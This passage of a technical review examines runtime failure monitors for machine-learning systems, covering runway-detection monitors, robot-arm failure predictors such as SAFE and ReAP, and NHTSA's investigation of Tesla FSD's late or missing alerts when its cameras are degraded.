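If nobody can agree on how to weigh missed failures against stops, a developer can compare systems by the failures they miss at a fixed alarm rate. This comparison also shows whether a correction identifies failures better or only makes the car stop more often, which raising the threshold on the raw confidence from 0.9 to 0.95 would also do. An anomaly-informed correction is worth its extra computation only if it prevents more failures with the same number of stops. Scaling with a single temperature cannot do this because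 it leaves the order of the frames unchanged. A correction that depends on the anomaly score can change that order, but the new order may not prevent more failures.

Mao and colleagues don't report the corrected predictor's average cost or how many failures it misses at a fixed alarm rate. They could calculate both from their existing recordings if they treated each frame as a separate decision and ignored how a stop affects later frames.

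## Monitors tested with a stop, a fallback or a driver

The penalty assigned to a stop, calculated frame by frame from recordings, is realistic only if the stop works. On a real machine, the alarm has to come early enough, the machine needs something safer to do, and people have to tolerate the false alarms. Most experiments test less than this, because researchers record a run, apply the monitor afterwards and count the correct alarms.

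### Runway detection during landing

An aircraft with vision-based landing works out its position from where the runway appears in the camera image. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of monitor for a network that finds the runway. They trained the network, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, generated with Google Earth Studio. YOLOv5-n is a small model from the same family as the detector in the study of missed people.

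| Monitor | What it checks | Type of signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating conditions | Whether the aircraft's position and tilt lie within a fixed landing cone, for example no more than 3 nautical miles from the runway | A rule |
| Unusual images | Whether brightness, saturation, entropy or the amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images | A raw anomaly score |
| Network behaviour | Whether the network's internal features fall outside boxes drawn around the features of correct detections | A feature test fitted to correct detections |

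None of these signals is a calibrated confidence. Dario and colleagues scored the monitors afterwards on single images, so no alarm changed an aircraft's path.

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. The table gives percentages of all test images, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other columns.

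| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Unusual images | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Conditions and unusual images | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
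| Unusual images and behaviour | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

All three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of the images to do so. The errors they caught made up 9.7% of all images, not much more than the 8.2% that rejecting as many images at random would have caught. The combined gain was almost the sum of the monitors' separate gains, which Dario and colleagues interpret as evidence that the monitors complement one another. But random rejection would produce a similar pattern, because rejecting more images always catches more errors.

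The monitors only slightly reduced the error rate among the images they accepted (last column). The behaviour monitor alone reduced it from 20.2% to 18.1%, and adding the other two reduced it only to 17.7%. The best pair was the conditions and behaviour monitors, which caught as many errors as the conditions and unusual-image monitors but rejected fewer correct images. A designer may still want the conditions monitor to reject every image from outside the landing cone, even when the network is right, because nobody has guaranteed that the network works there.

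The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. These are four of their 15 combinations of damage and severity, again in per cent of all images:

| Damage | Network wrong | Unusual images: errors caught | Unusual images: correct rejected | Behaviour: errors caught | Behaviour: correct rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong brightness | 60.5 | 60.5 | 39.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 |
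| Strong fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

The monitor for unusual images rejected every image with strong noise, which was sensible because the network was wrong on four out of five of them. It also rejected 95% of the images with strong fog, although the network was still right on 71% of them. It rejected about as many images with medium frosted blur as undamaged images, presumably because this blur barely changed the four properties the monitor measures.

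The behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the errors under strong noise, probably because the noise also disturbs the internal features the monitor depends on. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend removing clearly unusual images first and using the behaviour monitor on the rest. They consider the false rejection rate still too high for a safety-critical system.

### Failure predictors for robot arms

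Robot arms are a cheaper way to test monitors on complete runs. A vision-language-action model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "place the cup on the coaster", and outputs robot movements. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) note in *SAFE* that such models succeed in 80 to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60% of attempts at new ones.

SAFE is a learned failure predictor that takes features from the model's last layer and outputs a score that rises as failure becomes more likely. It is trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures, without labels for when they went wrong. Conformal prediction on successful runs sets the alarm threshold, which can change during a run. This is meant to limit the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which may not hold on a new task.

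The table gives the AUROC for separating failed runs from successful ones, in per cent, averaged over simulated tests.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest probability in the model's output (two of the four tests) | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance between features | 80.3 | 67.5 |
| Nearest neighbours among features | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE, adding up a score for each step | 81.4 | 78.0 |
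| SAFE, with a recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 |

On familiar tasks, the distances did almost as well as SAFE. They lost more on new tasks, where a scene can look unfamiliar whether or not the robot is failing. (These distances are not pure anomaly scores, because Gu and colleagues compared each run with both earlier successes and earlier failures.)

The AUROC uses the highest score in the whole run, so an alarm after the arm has dropped a cup counts as much as one before. In two examples from a real robot, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. Gu and colleagues also compared the alarms with the times when people judged that a run had failed, and report that SAFE can warn early and potentially before the failure. They scored recorded runs, including 780 on the real robot, and did not let the alarm stop the arm.

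Other monitors need no examples of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops methods that look for inconsistent behaviour. One of them, STAC, compares the overlapping parts of successive movement plans, assuming that a robot whose plans contradict each other will probably fail. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, STAC had an AUROC of 85.3% on new tasks for one model, better than SAFE, but 47.9% for another, slightly worse than guessing. They sampled 10 plans per step instead of the original 256, which may have weakened STAC.

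In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) tried to give earlier warnings by judging a movement before the arm makes it. One part of their monitor estimates the risk from the current image. Another part predicts the features of the image that would follow the proposed movement and estimates the risk from those. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. Like SAFE, it learns from successful and failed runs.

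The monitor was tested on a real robot with 40 runs per task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one, so random guessing scores 0.5. RND and LogpZO are anomaly scores trained only on successful runs.

| Task | Success rate of the robot | RND | LogpZO | SAFE | ReAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folding cloth | 60% | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.688 | 0.713 |
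| Stacking plates | 75% | 0.721 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| Picking up cubes | 50% | 0.695 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.800 |

On the plates, the difference between 0.892 and 0.900 is smaller than the effect of a single run. The advantage on the cubes is larger. LogpZO did nearly as well as the learned predictors on the plates but much worse on the other tasks, so an anomaly score that works well on one task may not be reliable on another.

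Liu and colleagues also measured when the alarms came. On the plates, their figures imply that the average alarm for a detected failure came 16 to 21% of the way through the run. Some methods raised alarms early only by raising many false ones. In one simulated test, a method called Diff-DAgger raised its first alarm 16% of the way through failed runs on average, but its balanced accuracy was 0.531. In another, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 0.808, but its average alarm came 81% of the way through, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. Averaged over four simulated tests, ReAP had a balanced accuracy of 0.800, and its average alarm came 41% of the way through.

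The proposed movement carries useful information. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a movement from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.764 to 0.665. But a percentage of the run does not show how many seconds remained before the failure became irreversible. The real robot also continued despite the alarms, so the experiment could not show whether stopping it would have prevented any failures.

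### A robot arm that acts on its score

Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, did let a score change what a robot did. Their arm picks up a coloured sweet and puts it in a bin. For each position $x$ of the gripper, the score is

$$h(x) = V(x)\, e^{-d(x)^2/2},$$

where $V$ measures how well the camera can see the target and $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the network's features for that view and its features in the demonstrations. The score is a raw measure of visibility and familiarity, not a calibrated probability.

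A recovery controller keeps the arm in the region where the score is good enough. If the network's proposed movement would take the arm out of that region, the controller substitutes the closest movement that would not, so the arm changes path instead of stopping. The table gives success rates on the real robot for two control networks.

| Condition | Network A alone | Network A with recovery | Network B alone | Network B with recovery |
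| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disturbance | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| New starting positions and disturbances on the way | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| New distracting objects | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| All of these | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

In closed-loop tests, recovery raised the success rate by 38 and 42 points in the hardest condition. It also raised it by 17 and 24 points with no disturbance, so some of the benefit probably comes from keeping the target in view rather than from responding to anything unusual. Ahmed and colleagues did not test visibility and familiarity separately.

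The familiarity part would probably not help in a dark room, because it uses computer-rendered views of the demonstration scene and so depends on where the gripper is, not on the current lighting. The robot also cannot have used the formula exactly as printed. With 512 features, the average squared distance of the demonstration images themselves would be about 512, which would make their scores practically zero, so the description must leave out some rescaling.

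Ahmed and colleagues report task success rates, but not collisions or how often the controller intervened unnecessarily. They do say the controller can be too cautious in tight spaces.

Their experiment used only an uncalibrated score, so it does not show whether calibration would have helped. The landing study, SAFE and ReAP also do not compare calibrated with uncalibrated confidence in the same closed loop, and the DonkeyCar did not use its corrected confidence while driving. A fair trial would use the same car, faults and fallback for both versions, with thresholds set so that both stop equally often in normal driving. If 20% of the faulty runs failed with the raw confidence and 10% with the corrected one, researchers would need about 200 faulty runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

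### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Cars on public roads already combine a monitor for degraded cameras with a human fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision, using only cameras to sense the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added what the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), calls a degradation detection system. This system is meant to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

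NHTSA began investigating Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.4 million vehicles. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The opening document for that analysis, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

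In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions with missing or late alerts. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It also noted Tesla's statement on an April 2025 earnings call that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon-counting",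 eliminates the problem with glare. Tesla says drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

The nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because NHTSA does not report how often FSD encountered glare or fog, how often it warned in time or how often it warned needlessly. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA listed no owner complaints when it opened the analysis, so the cases came from Tesla, mandatory crash reports and the media.

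On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency writes that the drivers may not have known that visibility had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, to alert the driver and to disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. It also requests material about an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system in all nine crashes.

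These documents do not attribute the crashes to miscalibrated confidence. NHTSA's letter mentions confidence scores only as one way the system might identify an obscured view. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can overcome, such as general darkness with the headlights on. The investigation therefore provides evidence about late and missing alarms, but not about how well FSD estimates probabilities.

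In July the defect was still an allegation. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Electrek's coverage, gives 12 August 2026 as the deadline for Tesla's reply, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond. NHTSA's documents up to July do not show what Tesla replied or where the case stood in December 2026.

### Enough time, and somewhere safe to go

A driver who gets a warning has to notice it, understand it and act. For a car at speed $v$ that starts braking $t$ seconds after the alarm and slows at a rate $a$, the stopping distance is

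$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles an hour) covers 45 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and another 64 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 109 metres to stop. If fog hides everything beyond 60 metres, an alarm that sounds only when a stationary vehicle comes into view is too late even if the car brakes by itself at once, because braking alone takes 64 metres. With the 1.5-second reaction time, the car could stop within 60 metres only if it were travelling at about 20 metres per second or less.

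The alarm therefore has to respond to the fog, not to the vehicle behind it. This is a good reason to measure how unusual or degraded the image is, even though such scores cause false alarms. The score also has to respond quickly. In the earlier example of mild blur, the DonkeyCar's perception score took five seconds to reach its maximum, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time.

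What the machine can safely do next depends on where it is. A robot arm over a table can usually hold still. An aircraft cannot stop, but the pilot can break off the landing and climb away. A car in a fast lane may have no good option. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so there is no evidence that a visibility alarm caused them, but the crashes show that a stationary car is not necessarily safe.

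The fallback also needs information that the fault has not damaged. If glare blinds the cameras of a car that has no other way to see the road, the car cannot reliably find the hard shoulder. The landing study's conditions monitor avoids this problem by using the aircraft's position and tilt, which would come from other sensors. A driver doesn't rely on the cameras, but fog and low sun impair human vision too. Hodge and colleagues recommend that engineers decide before deployment how the system should respond to an alert, including the immediate action and how to assess and fix the cause.

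### Few enough false alarms

The robots in the ReAP tests failed in 25 to 50% of their runs, whereas a machine fit for everyday use would fail far less often. This changes what an alarm means. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and stays silent in 90% of successful runs, which would match ReAP's balanced accuracy on the plates. In 10,000 runs, it would produce these alarms:

| Share of runs that fail | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
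| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2,250 | 750 | 75% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 1% |

At a failure rate of 1%, the monitor raises 11 false alarms for every correct one. A driver who has learned this from experience may well stop reacting to its alarms.

A gentler response makes false alarms more tolerable. Ahmed and colleagues' controller changes the movement as little as possible, so an unnecessary intervention may cause only a small detour. A car could similarly slow down a little when its confidence drops slightly and prompt the driver to take over only when it drops a lot. A graded confidence suits this better than an on/off alarm, provided it responds in time.

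According to 快科技, NHTSA's questions also cover a 2024 change in which Tesla turned FSD's degradation alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to miss a real warning.
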